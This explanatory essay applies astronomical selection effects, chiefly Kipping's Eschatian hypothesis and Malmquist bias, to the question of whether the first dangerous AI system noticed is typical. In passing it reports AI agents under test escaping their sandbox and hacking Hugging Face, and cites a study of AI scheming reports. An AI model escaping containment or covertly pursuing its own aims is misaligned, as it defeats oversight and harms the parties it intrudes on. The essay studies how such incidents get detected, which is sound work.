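# Does the first dangerous AI system to be noticed resemble the rest? Astronomical selection effects applied to AI detection

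## The claim and the terms needed to test it

The first dangerous AI system that people notice may not be representative of the dangerous systems that exist, because of selection effects. A *selection effect* is a difference between the cases people observe and the cases that exist, caused by how people observe them. If the first system detected is typical, a regulator can plan for more like it. If people noticed it because it was unusually conspicuous, the others probably look different, and there may be many more of them than one case suggests.

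Astronomers have dealt with this problem for at least a century. For example, about a third of the stars visible to the naked eye are giants, swollen stars late in their lives, although giants make up fewer than one percent of all stars. These figures come from *The Eschatian Hypothesis* (Kipping, 2025), a short paper by a Columbia University astronomer about the search for alien civilizations. The eye registers a star only if enough of its light arrives, and starlight weakens with distance, so giants are visible from much farther away than faint stars. Even Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun, is too faint to see without a powerful telescope, according to the website Centauri Dreams.

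This is Malmquist bias, named after the Swedish astronomer Gunnar Malmquist, who described it in 1922. *Linear Regression with Unknown Truncation Beyond Gaussian Features* (2026), a statistics paper, attributes it to the fact that an instrument can observe only objects whose apparent brightness exceeds some threshold. *Loudness* is the strength of the signal a source emits in the channel an observer is watching. For a star it is luminosity, and for an AI system it could be network traffic, power use, damage or a test score. The *detection threshold* is the weakest received signal that the observer registers as a detection. Loudness is specific to a channel, so a group of AI agents can flood an internal network without drawing an unusual amount of power.

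The *detectability exponent* measures how fast the number of detectable sources grows with their loudness. Geometry fixes its value for stars spread evenly through space, but not for AI systems, so their exponent has to be determined another way.

A strong selection effect can make an extreme first detection far more likely than the number of such objects would suggest, without making it the most likely outcome. Giants are over-represented more than thirtyfold among visible stars, but about two of every three visible stars are something else, so a visible star picked at random would probably not be a giant.

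### The Eschatian Hypothesis

Kipping's Eschatian hypothesis (from the Greek *eschatos*, "last") is that the first alien technological civilization anyone confirms will most likely be atypical, unusually loud and plausibly in a temporary, unstable or even terminal phase. He based the idea on giant stars and supernovae (exploding stars), which are very bright and brief and appear in observations far more often than their rarity would suggest. Kipping thinks a global nuclear war would be the brightest display a civilization like ours could produce.

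Kipping calls it unproven that loud civilizations, which are presumably rare, would outnumber quiet ones among detections, and uses a toy model (a deliberately simplified calculation) to work out when they would. The hypothesis claims that the first civilization detected would be loud, atypical and short-lived, and any of these three claims could be false while the others are true.

Loudness means only signal strength. The first detection need not be loud, because a weak source can cross the threshold if it is close or if the observer is looking straight at it. Closeness has no exact equivalent for AI systems, but a small irregularity inside a closely monitored laboratory may well be noticed before a large one on servers where nobody reads the logs.

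Judging whether a detection is atypical requires comparing it with the rest of its class, which nobody can do until more members have been found. An atypical source may differ in kind from most of its class, or it may be an ordinary member observed at an unusual moment. Giant stars, for example, are largely ordinary stars at a late stage, and the Sun will become one in about five billion years. Kipping's model leaves open what share of civilizations ever become loud, and includes the limiting case in which all of them do. The distinction matters for AI because withdrawing a misbehaving system may be enough if its design is rare, but if it is a widely used model in an uncommon situation, other copies may do the same thing when the situation recurs.

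*Discovery bias* is the tendency of the first known member of a class to be more extreme than is typical of the class, because people would not have noticed a weaker one or would not have believed it. For example, they could easily blame faulty equipment for an odd reading just above the detection threshold.

The claim that the first detection is short-lived has the least support. Kipping writes that instability is "not strictly required" for the bias to appear, and supports the claim with two older ideas about civilizations, that unsustainable growth cuts them short and that a "Great Filter" stops nearly all of them from lasting and spreading. Neither idea is about software.

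A long-lived source can produce a brief signal. A *transient* is a source or signal that lasts a short time compared with the life of the thing producing it. In the toy model, a loud civilization is quiet for the rest of its lifetime, and the calculation does not require the loud phase to come at the end. The *duty cycle* is the fraction of a population's total lifetime spent in the loud state. It is low if few members ever become loud, or if many do but only briefly. An AI agent that floods a network for an hour and then returns to routine work has produced a transient. If its operator shuts it down because of the flood, the agent is short-lived too, but only because it was detected, whereas detecting a star does not shorten its life.

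Kipping's paper concerns alien civilizations and does not discuss AI. A literature search in December 2026 found no published work that applies the hypothesis to AI systems. The application is therefore original analysis and depends on its own arguments.

Parts of it have precedents. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) models how the choice of where to test distorts estimates of how dangerous AI has become. In one scenario, evaluators concentrate their effort above the danger threshold and do little testing below it. Their estimate lags further behind the actual danger as models grow more dangerous, and they have little chance of detecting when a model crosses the threshold. Writers on AI risk have also argued informally that the first AI system to attack people openly would be one that badly overestimated its chances. That argument is about which system acts first,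 whereas Kipping's is about which one observers find first, and a system can act for a long time before anyone finds it.

### Anomalous deployments and capability spikes

An *anomalous deployment* consists of AI systems running at large scale in a way that their developer, host or regulator did not intend or know of. In July 2026, for example, AI agents under test at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Only one of the parties needs to be unaware. If a company deliberately runs thousands of agents without telling a regulator, the deployment is anomalous to the regulator but not to the company. The definition also does not require harm. Harm is only one of the channels in which a deployment can be loud, so loudness is not a reliable sign of danger.

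A *capability spike* is a rise in what AI can do that is clearly above the earlier trend, in one skill or in general. For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10 percent in early 2026 on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. The later Claude Fable 5 scored 88 percent, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had scored about 75 percent on the same tier, so the rise was much larger for Anthropic's models than for the field as a whole.

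General measures raise the same difficulty. The research group Epoch AI maintains an index of overall AI capability. Its top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. These models work through a problem in steps before answering. Models without that ability have gained 6 points a year. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, which is above what the earlier trend for reasoning models would have predicted, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). The same score would look far more abrupt if it were compared with the slower trend for models without reasoning.

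Measures can also disagree, so a spike that is obvious on one test may not appear on another. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up on three measures but no sign of one on a fourth, which used a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. It suggests that recent training has not focused on work under such constraints, though it also warns that the data from before reasoning models cover only about a year.

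### From occurrence to publication

People often use "detection" for any of four separate events: something happens; a log, instrument or witness records it; someone recognizes the record for what it is; and someone makes it public. The first AI system to misbehave in some way, the first recorded doing so, the first recognized and the first made public may be four different systems. Kipping's hypothesis is about a first *confirmed* detection, which requires at least recognition.

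Years can separate these events. In 2007 Duncan Lorimer and colleagues reported the first fast radio burst, a flash of radio waves from outside our galaxy that lasted less than five milliseconds. *Astronomical Anomalies* (2023) recounts that Lorimer and a student, David Narkevic, found it in archived data that the Parkes radio telescope had recorded some years earlier. Nobody had recognized the burst until then. A *retrospective search* goes through stored records for cases that people missed at the time, so it can find only cases whose records were kept.

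Capability spikes are also subject to this delay, because a change in trend can be seen only after later data points confirm it. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates an acceleration to April 2024, using data that include a model from November 2025.

Publication can even come before full recognition. Hugging Face disclosed its break-in on July 16, 2026, four days before OpenAI connected its own agents to it. CBS News' *OpenAI says its technology, on its own, carried out "unprecedented" hack* quotes OpenAI calling it an "unprecedented cyber incident". Strictly, "unprecedented" can only mean that no one had recognized a similar incident before.

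*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) divides the path more finely, into six filters between an AI incident and a public database. The harm must be detectable, someone must attribute it to AI, a record must survive, and the record must reach a person who reports it. The database must then pick up the report, and the report must fit the database's definitions. The biases multiply, so if one type of incident were twice as likely as another to pass each filter, it would be over-represented relative to the other by a factor of 64.

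According to Mengesha and colleagues, the incidents most likely to be noticed are acute, dramatic and novel, with a vocal English-speaking victim. Their example is an American chatbot whose shocking output goes viral. They contrast this with a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalizes people in certain postcodes and is replaced before anyone formally names the pattern. The noticed incidents are unrepresentative, like the stars visible to the naked eye, although distance plays no part in their selection.

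Whether a system is recognized as dangerous depends on how hard observers look and how they define danger. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI, notes that companies investing more in detection find more violations. A company with a longer list of violations than another may therefore only be searching harder. *Categorizing Selection Effects*, an informal essay, suggests asking whether a slightly different form of the thing one is looking for would count as noise under the current definition.

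Published reports are also a selected sample of incidents. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) collected posts from the social network X that reported apparent scheming, meaning AI systems covertly pursuing aims their users do not share. The paper says its sample is likely to overrepresent behavior dramatic enough to make someone post, and to miss incidents seen by professional developers bound by confidentiality or by users who did not understand what they had seen. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) likewise says that incident databases "preferentially capture high-visibility events".

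The law does little to correct this. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities but, as Mengesha and colleagues point out, gives those authorities no mandate to publish the reports. California's law on frontier AI developers doesn't require public disclosure either.

The number of published AI incidents depends on who compiles the record. By mid-2026 the AI Incident Database, which relies on volunteers' submissions and human editors, held 1,460 incidents. The OECD's monitor, which uses language models to sort news stories, held 9,218, although Mengesha and colleagues think the two probably draw on many of the same sources. The gap comes partly from slightly different definitions and probably also from the OECD monitor's four-day window for grouping articles, which can split one incident into several entries.

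Neither total gives the *completeness* of the record, which is the fraction of real cases of a given kind and strength that a detector finds. Completeness can also differ sharply between stages. A developer's logs may hold nearly every instance of some misbehavior that never appears in the public databases.

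## How much loudness helps a source to be found first

Observers are likely to find rare, loud sources before common, quiet ones only if the extra loudness outweighs the rarity. In Kipping's toy model, whether it does depends on three numbers: how much louder the loud sources are, the duty cycle (the share of time spent loud) and the detectability exponent, which is 3/2 for sources spread evenly through space.

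### The 3/2 rule

Light from a star spreads over a sphere whose area grows with the square of the distance. A source of luminosity L at distance r therefore delivers a signal of

S = L / (4πr²)

to each square metre that faces it. Suppose an instrument registers every source that delivers at least S_min. The greatest distance at which it can detect the source is then

r_max = √(L / (4πS_min))

A source 100 times as luminous is detectable ten times as far away. If the observer searches in every direction, the number of such sources within range depends on the volume of a sphere with that radius, which is 1,000 times as large. The exponent is 3/2 because the range grows as the square root of luminosity and the volume grows as the cube of the range. Centauri Dreams gives the same example in its account of Kipping's paper, where a civilization 100 times louder than its peers becomes 1,000 times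 more detectable.

"More detectable" here means that more sources are within range, not that an observer is 1,000 times more likely to notice any particular one. Making a source louder does not change the count if it was already within range.

The same geometry determines how many sources an observer finds above each signal threshold. Halving the threshold multiplies the count by about 2.8 (2 to the power 3/2). *Evolution of active galactic nuclei* (2012) shows that this holds for any mixture of luminosities, provided that the sources fill flat space evenly and their population does not change over time. An observer can therefore estimate the exponent by counting how many detections exceed each signal level, without knowing how luminous any source is.

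The rule can strongly distort a sample of supernovae. In *Nearby Supernova Rates from the Lick Observatory Supernova Search*, Li, Leaman and colleagues (2010) assembled a sample of 175 supernovae that was close to complete within a fixed distance. For the common Type Ia supernovae, they used model light curves with peak magnitudes from −17.5 to −19.5, a factor of about 6.3 in luminosity. By the 3/2 rule, a telescope with a fixed threshold could detect the brightest of these in about 16 times as much space as the faintest.

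Li and colleagues also calculated what such a telescope would record. Luminous supernovae were over-represented, as expected. Brightness also varied less than in the complete sample, so someone who saw only the telescope's sample would think supernovae were more alike than they are. These results were calculated from the complete sample, so they illustrate the rule without testing it.

### Kipping's condition

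Suppose that civilizations fill space evenly and that each has a duty cycle of d. If d is small, nearly all civilizations are quiet at any given moment. If a loud civilization is k times as luminous as a quiet one, it is detectable throughout a volume k^(3/2) times as large. Multiplying the fraction that are loud by the extra volume gives

loud detections ÷ quiet detections ≈ d × k^(3/2)

Loud civilizations make up most of the detections when this is greater than 1, which requires k to exceed d^(−2/3).

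Kipping's main example is a duty cycle of one in a million, as for a civilization that lasts ten million years and is loud for ten years. For a loud civilization to be more likely to be found first, the loud phase must be more than 10,000 times as luminous as the quiet one. At exactly 10,000 times, loud civilizations are detectable 100 times as far away, and so throughout a million times the volume, which cancels their rarity.

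Giant stars give less extreme numbers. If giants were one percent of all stars, they would make up a third of the visible ones if they were about 13 times as luminous as the rest, and half if they were about 21 times as luminous. (This treats every giant as equally luminous, and every other star too, which is far from true.)

Kipping points out that a loud phase may take only a modest amount of energy, even at 10,000 times a civilization's usual output. If the phase lasts a millionth of the civilization's life, it releases about 1 percent of the energy that the civilization emits over its lifetime. Shorter phases need even less. A phase that lasts a billionth of the civilization's life must be a million times as luminous as usual, but it releases only about 0.1 percent of the lifetime energy.

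This happens because concentrating a fixed amount of energy into a shorter time increases the expected number of detections when the exponent is greater than 1. If a loud phase releases the same energy in a hundredth of the time, it is 100 times as luminous and detectable throughout 1,000 times the volume. Only a hundredth as many civilizations are loud at any moment, so the expected number of loud detections rises tenfold. The observer still has to be looking when the signal arrives.

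The figure of 1 percent holds only if every civilization goes through a loud phase. If only some do, the relevant duty cycle is that of the whole population, which is the fraction q of civilizations that ever become loud multiplied by the fraction d of their lives for which they are loud. If q is 1 percent and d is still one in a million, the population's duty cycle is one in 100 million, and the loud phase must be about 215,000 times as luminous as an ordinary civilization.

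Suppose also that all civilizations have the same lifetime energy budget, and that those that never become loud spend it at a steady rate. A civilization that does become loud must then release about 22 percent of its budget during a millionth of its life. In general the required share is

d^(1/3) ÷ q^(2/3)

The share of its energy budget that a loud civilization must release reaches 100 percent when q, the fraction of civilizations that ever become loud, is 0.1 percent. If q is any smaller, each loud civilization would have to release more energy than it has, so the condition can hold only if loud civilizations have larger budgets than quiet ones.

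The energy argument is therefore much weaker if only a rare kind of civilization is ever loud than if most civilizations pass through a loud stage. Kipping's comparison with giant stars fits the second case better.

### Detectors with other exponents

Kipping's condition uses only the exponent 3/2. Extending it to other values is original analysis, although each step rests on standard results.

The signal an observer receives is the source's loudness multiplied by its *exposure*, the signal received per unit of loudness. For a star, exposure is 1/(4πr²), which depends only on the distance r. For other sources, it could depend on who is watching, what they record and how much of the signal is blocked. An observer detects a source if the signal received is above the threshold, so a source that is k times as loud needs only 1/k of the exposure.

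Suppose that the fraction of sources with exposure greater than x falls as x^(−p). Cutting the required exposure by a factor of k then brings k^p times as many sources within reach. This p is the detectability exponent. Kipping's condition becomes

d × k^p > 1, or k > d^(−1/p)

The argument also works when loudness varies continuously. *Extremal dependence of random scale constructions* (2018) states the relevant result, Breiman's lemma. If two random quantities are independent, the first has a power-law tail with exponent p, and very large values of the second are rare enough, then their product has a tail with the same exponent. The size of that tail is proportional to the average of the second quantity's p-th power.

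If exposure is the first quantity and loudness the second, the number of detections is proportional to the average of loudness^p. The lemma describes only the far end of the distribution, so it applies best when an observer can detect only a small, unusually well-exposed part of the population, as is likely at the time of a first detection.

A low value of p means that exposure is very uneven. Among sources that reach a given level of exposure, about one in 32 also reaches ten times that level when p = 3/2, and about one in three does when p = 1/2. When exposures differ that much, whether an observer finds a source depends mostly on where it is and only slightly on how loud it is.

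At p = 0, loudness makes no difference. For example, a security camera records a small theft in its view as reliably as a large one, and records neither if it happens in the next room. At the opposite extreme, every source has nearly the same exposure. If all of them are just below the threshold, a small increase in loudness makes them all detectable, and p is much higher than 3/2 over that small range.

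The intermediate cases depend on how the sources are arranged in space. *The Pulsar Contribution to the Gamma-Ray Background* (2009) derives how the number of sources falls with signal strength when they are spread evenly along a line, across a plane or through space. The results correspond to p = 1/2, 1 and 3/2, respectively. *Scintillation-Induced Intermittency in SETI*, a study by Cordes, Lazio and Sagan of radio searches for alien civilizations, gives matching results for transmitters in a disk and in a sphere.

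| Exponent p | Example | Increase in detectable sources if they are 100 times louder | Loudness ratio needed at a duty cycle of one in 100 | Loudness ratio needed at a duty cycle of one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3/2 | Sources spread through space | 1,000-fold | 22 | 10,000 |
| 1 | Sources spread across a plane | 100-fold | 100 | 1 million |
| 1/2 | Sources spread along a line | 10-fold | 10,000 | 1 trillion |
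| 0 | Sources either fully in view or hidden | None | No ratio is enough | No ratio is enough |

The energy condition changes just as sharply with p. If every civilization is loud for a millionth of its life, the loud phase must account for about 1 percent of lifetime energy at p = 3/2, half at p = 1, and all but about a millionth at p = 1/2. Below p = 1, concentrating energy into a short burst reduces the expected number of detections.

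Real populations do not always have the exponent that simple geometry suggests. Pulsars, the rapidly spinning remnants of dead stars, are an example. According to *The Pulsar Contribution to the Gamma-Ray Background*, modelled counts of the brightest millisecond pulsars, which are old and widely scattered, fall almost as they would for sources spread evenly through space. Ordinary pulsars are brightest when young, when they lie mainly in the Galaxy's spiral arms. Their exponent is between those for a line and a plane. So two kinds of pulsar in the same galaxy, seen by the same telescope, can have quite different values of p.

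Measured values of p can also be uncertain. McGregor, Hessels and colleagues (2026), in *Debiasing the Observed Fast Radio Burst Population with the CHIME/FRB Selection Function*, obtained an exponent of 1.07 for fast radio bursts, compared with 1.41 in an earlier analysis. They attribute part of the difference from the expected 1.5 to their method. At a duty cycle of one in a million, the required loudness ratio would be about 18,000 with an exponent of 1.41 and about 400,000 with 1.07. Astronomers are this unsure even with thousands of bursts recorded by one telescope, so a value of p assumed for a less familiar kind of detector deserves little confidence.

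### The chance that the first detection is loud

Suppose that an observer detects several types of source independently, each at a steady average rate. The chance that the first detection belongs to a particular type is

rate for that type ÷ sum of the rates for all types

If observers detect loud civilizations once a century on average and quiet ones once every three centuries, the first civilization detected has a 75 percent chance of being loud. Calculating a detection rate from the number of detectable sources also requires knowing how long the signals last and how often observers look.

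If the rates are in the same proportion as the numbers in Kipping's formula, exactly meeting his condition gives only a 50 percent chance that the first detection is loud. With a duty cycle of one in a million and p = 3/2, raising that chance to 90 percent requires a loudness ratio of about 43,000, and raising it to 99 percent requires about 214,000. At p = 1, a 90 percent chance requires a ratio of 9 million.

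With more than two types, the first detection can be likely to be loud even though no single loud type is likely to come first. Suppose that ten loud types each have a 6 percent chance of coming first and one quiet type has a 40 percent chance. The first detection will probably be loud, but the quiet type is the best single guess. It is therefore safer to predict that the first detection will be unusual than to predict how it will be unusual.

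Under the formula, the first, second and hundredth detections all have the same chance of being loud, as long as the rates stay the same. A more sensitive instrument does not change that chance, because lowering the threshold in endless, evenly filled space increases loud and quiet detections by the same factor. In the toy model, later detections are more informative only because there are more of them to compare.

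If space has an edge, the observer eventually finds all the loud sources within range and can then add only quiet ones. *Artificial Broadcasts as Galactic Populations* (Lacki 2025) describes a similar pattern in radio surveys, which find both bright but rare galaxies with active nuclei and faint but common normal galaxies. The two classes should appear as separate features in the counts once a survey goes deep enough. When loud sources run out in this way, an early sample can be more biased than a later one from a better instrument. This is closer to what people usually have in mind when they distrust first discoveries.

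### Which assumptions matter

The toy model assumes that sources are spread evenly through space, that each has one of two fixed luminosities, that loud and quiet sources are equally well exposed, and that a single threshold determines whether a source is detected. None of these assumptions is exactly true even in astronomy. For example, the CHIME radio telescope has no single threshold for fast radio bursts because its sensitivity varies across the sky, as McGregor and colleagues explain.

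Gas between the stars can make a distant radio source appear to flicker, an effect called scintillation. A chance fluctuation can lift a source above the detection threshold when it would otherwise be too faint. If every source flickered in the way Cordes and colleagues describe, the number detectable in evenly filled space would rise by about a third for loud and quiet sources alike, so their ratio would stay the same. Cordes and colleagues also found that flickering makes a first detection quite likely and a second detection of the same source very unlikely, so a steady transmitter could look like a short-lived one.

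Exposure has a more direct effect. If loud sources tend to occur where they get a tenth of the exposure that quiet ones get, they must be ten times louder to produce as many detections.

The shape of the space matters more. The 3/2 rule fails once an observer can see past the edge of the population. *Bayesian approach to SETI* (2018) calculates that the chance of detection stops rising at a range of about 90,000 light-years, because the Galaxy is finite. The Galaxy is also a disk, so the exponent starts falling from 3/2 toward 1 at much shorter ranges.

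For example, suppose civilizations fill a disk 1,000 light-years thick and an ordinary one is detectable from 100 light-years away. Loud civilizations with a duty cycle of one in a million still have to be detectable across a million times the volume. That requires a detection distance of 10,000 light-years in endless space, but about 36,500 light-years in the disk, even if the disk has no outer edge. The required loudness ratio therefore rises from 10,000 to about 130,000.

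The exponent p is the assumption that matters most. If the duty cycle is wrong by a factor of ten, the required loudness ratio at p = 3/2 changes by a factor of less than five. For a duty cycle of one in a million, the ratio calculated with p = 3/2 is wrong by a factor of 100 if p is really 1, and by a factor of 100 million if p is 1/2.

After the exponent, the result depends most on how loudness varies within the population. Many populations have a continuous range of loudness, with the number of sources per unit of loudness falling as loudness^(−a). Loud sources then dominate the detections if a is less than 1 + p, which is 2.5 for sources spread through space and 2 for sources spread across a plane. Quiet sources dominate if a is greater. Lacki likewise finds that whether the limits are tighter for bright or faint alien broadcasts depends on the slope of the distribution.

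The radio luminosities of millisecond pulsars have a slope of about 2, according to *The Pulsar Contribution to the Gamma-Ray Background*. Each tenfold range of luminosity therefore has about a tenth as many pulsars as the range below it. If pulsars filled space evenly, a telescope could detect the brighter group across 32 times the volume and would find about three times as many of them. If they all lay in a plane, it would find equal numbers in every range.

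The same paper shows that detections can make the fainter of two populations look brighter. It estimates that a typical millisecond pulsar emits about 20 times as much gamma radiation as a typical ordinary pulsar. But among detected pulsars, the ordinary ones appeared more luminous, because they came from the bright end of a very different distribution. The paper warns against drawing conclusions from the "tip of the iceberg".

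Nobody knows how loudness is distributed among alien civilizations. *Bayesian approach to SETI* treats it as an open question whether a plausible distribution exists. *Constraints on extragalactic transmitters via Breakthrough Listen* (2022) cautions that radio astronomers are used to power laws spanning many orders of magnitude, but have no evidence that alien transmitters vary so widely. If they do not, there may be no civilizations 10,000 times louder than the rest, and the first one detected could be fairly ordinary.

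## Whether a short-lived signal is easier or harder to find

A long-lasting signal is easier to find than an equally loud brief one, because it is more likely to be active when someone looks. Kipping's hypothesis still predicts that the first signal detected will be short-lived, because the brief phase in his model is also the loud one. Five years earlier, *Contact Inequality* (Kipping, Frank and Scharf, 2020) argued the opposite, that the first civilization humanity contacts will probably be older than our own.

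The papers also favour different searches. According to the 2020 paper, pollution and climate change are unlikely to reveal a much more advanced civilization, because such a civilization could not have sustained them for long. The 2025 paper recommends scanning wide areas of sky often for any unexplained transient. The better advice depends on how a signal's loudness changes with its duration, and on whether observers watch continuously or only occasionally.

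### Equally loud sources

The number of sources active at any moment is the rate at which they appear multiplied by their average lifetime. If ten civilizations appear every century and each lasts 1,000 years, about 100 exist at a time. *The Impact of the Temporal Distribution of Communicating Civilizations on their Detectability* (Balbi, 2017) identifies this relation as Little's law, a result from the study of queues. The law holds only if the population is steady.

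An observer who takes a single snapshot finds sources in proportion to how long they last. Kipping and colleagues compare this to an old forest, where trees that live more than 1,000 years might be 1 percent of all the trees that ever grow there but 10 percent of those standing on a given day.

Weighting each source by its lifetime L gives

average lifetime of detected sources = average of L² ÷ average of L

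Kipping and colleagues assume that lifetimes follow an exponential distribution, in which a civilization's chance of ending in the next year does not depend on its age. The average lifetime of detected civilizations is then exactly twice the true average. If the true average is 1,000 years, 63 percent of all civilizations last less than that, but only 26 percent of detected ones do. The factor of two is specific to this distribution, and there would be no bias if every civilization lasted equally long.

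Balbi and Ćirković (2021), in *Longevity is the key factor in the search for technosignatures*, found a much stronger effect. They simulated a million technosignatures (signs of technology that an observer could detect from afar) within 1,000 light-years of Earth. The durations ranged from one year to a billion years, with equal numbers in each tenfold range. Nearly all the technosignatures detectable today lasted about a million years or more.

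Balbi and Ćirković also calculated how many technosignatures must have appeared nearby over the Galaxy's history for one to be detectable now. They found that it takes ten million if each lasts 1,000 years, but only ten if each lasts a billion. Ten million is roughly the number of star systems in the region, so they consider the short-lived case unrealistic. However, their result cannot count against Kipping's hypothesis, which depends on differences in signal strength, because they deliberately ignore strength and treat each technosignature as either detectable or not.

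Detection depends on how long a signal lasts, and a signal can outlast its source. A space probe, for example, can outlast the civilization that launched it. *The Case for Technosignatures* (Wright, Haqq-Misra and colleagues, 2022) argues for this reason that humanity's short technological record is a poor guide to how long technosignatures last, and that a few extremely long-lived ones could dominate the average.

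A source can also become undetectable while it is still active. Garrett (2026), in *SETI's blind spot*, models civilizations that move on to technology our instruments cannot detect. A civilization whose technology doubles in capability every 100 years stays detectable for about 2,000 years, while one whose technology doubles every five years stays detectable for about 100. If both kinds arose equally often and produced equally strong signals, a search at a single moment would find the slow developers about 20 times as often.

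### Populations with many short-lived sources

Long-lived sources can be over-represented among detections and still be a minority of them, as giants are among visible stars. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (Balbi and Grimaldi, 2024) makes this objection to the earlier papers, one of which Balbi co-wrote. Lindy's law holds that a technology's expected remaining life is proportional to its current age. It implies a power law in which the number of sources per year of lifetime L falls as L^(−n), with n greater than 2. If the law is stated for the median remaining life instead of the average, n only has to be greater than 1.

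Balbi and Grimaldi allow durations from one year to a billion years. If n is 3, 95 percent of all signals last less than about 4.5 years, and 95 percent of detected signals last less than 20. A longer signal is still more likely to be caught in a snapshot, but very long signals are so rare that the first one detected would almost certainly be short-lived. Long-lived signals make up most detections only if n is below about 2.

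Short signals are expected to be more common because transmitters need energy and maintenance for as long as they operate. That reasoning doesn't apply to relics that survive unattended. *Dust to Dust* (2026) argues for seeking such relics, noting that Earth has had radio broadcasting for only about a century. An alien visitor arriving at a random time in Earth's past would almost certainly have missed the broadcasts.

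Detecting a short-lived signal first also requires a very large population of signals. With n above 2, about ten billion must have been sent over the Galaxy's history, or about one a year, for one to be detectable today, even by an observer who can search the whole Galaxy.

### Sources that release the same total energy

The 2020 and 2025 results are compatible, because they make different assumptions about loudness. The general rule that connects them is original analysis. Suppose that sources appear at a steady rate and that each releases the same energy E over a duration t. Each then has a loudness of E/t. The number active at any moment is proportional to t, and the number within range grows as loudness to the power p, so in a single snapshot

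detections ∝ t × (E/t)^p ∝ t^(1−p)

This agrees with the earlier finding that concentrating energy into a shorter time increases detections only if p is greater than 1. At p = 3/2, detections vary as t^(−1/2), matching the formula in Kipping's 2025 paper.

In the 2020 model, loudness does not depend on duration, so detections are proportional to duration t. More generally, loudness might fall with duration as t^(−g), where g ranges from 0 for equally loud sources to 1 for sources with equal energy. Detections then vary as t^(1−gp), so shorter-lived sources are detected more often if g exceeds 1/p, which is 2/3 when sources fill space evenly.

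Kipping and colleagues anticipated such a reversal in 2020, writing that contact would probably be with less advanced civilizations if the overall chance of detection fell with lifetime. They were thinking of civilizations that become harder to detect as they develop, and doubted this would matter much. A fixed energy budget has the same effect even if no civilization hides.

The rule can also be combined with the power law for lifetimes. Long-lived sources make up most detections if

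n + gp < 2

For equally loud sources, g is 0 and the limit is n = 2, which is where Balbi and Grimaldi found the change. The simulation by Balbi and Ćirković corresponds to n = 1. If the simulated technosignatures all released the same energy and were spread evenly through infinite space, n + g would be 2.5 and their conclusion would reverse. Detections of signals lasting around 1,000 years would outnumber detections of those lasting around a million years by about 32 to 1.

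Most exploding stars do not fit the assumption that short and long events release equal energy. *Theoretical Models of Optical Transients* (2017) simulated many kinds of stellar explosion and outburst and found that, for most energy sources, longer events are also brighter. Events lasting ten days or less are nearly always dim, so most are harder to find both because they are faint and because they are visible for less time. The main exception is the afterglow of a gamma-ray burst whose jet points towards Earth, but such bursts happen only about 0.1 percent as often as supernovae from collapsing massive stars.

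### Continuous watching

All these results are for a snapshot. An observer who instead watches continuously for a time W detects signals of duration t that begin during the watch or up to t before it, so the number detected is proportional to W + t. *Calculating transient rates from surveys* (Carbone, van der Horst and colleagues, 2016) uses this exposure to estimate how often transients occur.

*Spacetime contactability in Galactic civilization networks* (Tsumura, 2026) covers the case where all civilizations have the same lifespan and range. A civilization that listens throughout its life hears, on average, twice as many others as are active within range at any one moment, because W equals t and W + t is therefore 2t.

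If signals are equally loud and the watch is much longer than any of them, their duration hardly affects how many are detected. Suppose that 4-day and 40-day signals begin equally often. A snapshot detects ten times as many of the longer ones, but a ten-year watch detects only about 1 percent more. If the signals release equal energy instead, the number detected over a long watch varies with duration t as t^(−p), so brief signals are over-represented for any p above zero.

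A duty cycle of one in a million, for which a snapshot requires a loudness ratio of 10,000, could also mean 4 loud days in a 10,000-year history, as Kipping notes. During ten years of unbroken watching, however, one such civilization in 1,000 goes loud at some point. Kipping's condition becomes

(1/1,000) × k^(3/2) > 1

so the required loudness ratio k is only about 100. The loud phase then needs about 0.01 percent of the civilization's lifetime energy, compared with 1 percent for a snapshot.

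This calculation holds only if coverage is complete. If gaps cause the observer to miss 90 percent of the bursts, the required ratio rises from 100 to about 460. Reducing those gaps usually means surveying less sky. *Theoretical Models of Optical Transients* notes that frequent visits require a much smaller survey area, even for a telescope with a large field of view. This trade-off makes Kipping's recommended search harder to carry out.

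The detector must also respond quickly enough. If it averages the signal over a year, a 4-day burst at 100 times the usual luminosity only about doubles the average. The burst would need to reach about 9,000 times the usual luminosity to raise the average a hundredfold, so averaging over a year would remove most of the benefit of continuous watching.

Finally, the detection threshold must be the same for brief and steady signals. If astronomers combined ten years of images to reveal fainter steady sources, they would find more quiet civilizations but not more short bursts.

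The ratio of 100 also counts quiet civilizations that were already within range on the first day. If the first look finds nothing, new detections must come from civilizations that have just appeared or just gone loud. In the toy model, each civilization appears once and goes loud once, so a loud phase only about 1.6 times as luminous as the quiet one is enough to make the next detection more likely to be loud than quiet. The longer people watch one channel without finding a steady source, the more reason they have to expect the next detection to be a transient.

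### Periodic checks

Many observers check at intervals because they can neither watch continuously nor rely on a single look. This creates a bias that doctors who screen for cancer call *length bias*. Screening aims to find tumours before they cause symptoms. Slow-growing tumours usually remain detectable but symptom-free for longer, so a test is more likely to catch them.

Suppose that slow and fast tumours arise equally often, but slow ones are detectable for four years before they cause symptoms and fast ones for only three months. A test every two years catches every slow tumour but only one fast tumour in eight. Patients discover the other fast tumours through symptoms between tests. Patients whose tumours were caught by screening would live longer on average than the others even if early treatment did nothing, because most of their tumours would be slow. A single test would be even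 more biased, finding 16 slow tumours for every fast one.

Carbone and colleagues measured the same effect for a radio survey in which the LOFAR telescope observed one patch of sky in 11-minute sessions between March and August 2013, with gaps of up to about 30 days. They simulated two million transients, lasting from 30 seconds to 2,000 days, and checked which ones the survey would have caught. It would have caught only about 3 percent of very bright bursts shorter than five minutes, which matches the share of the period that LOFAR spent observing. It would have caught every sufficiently bright transient that lasted longer than the longest gap but less time than the whole survey.

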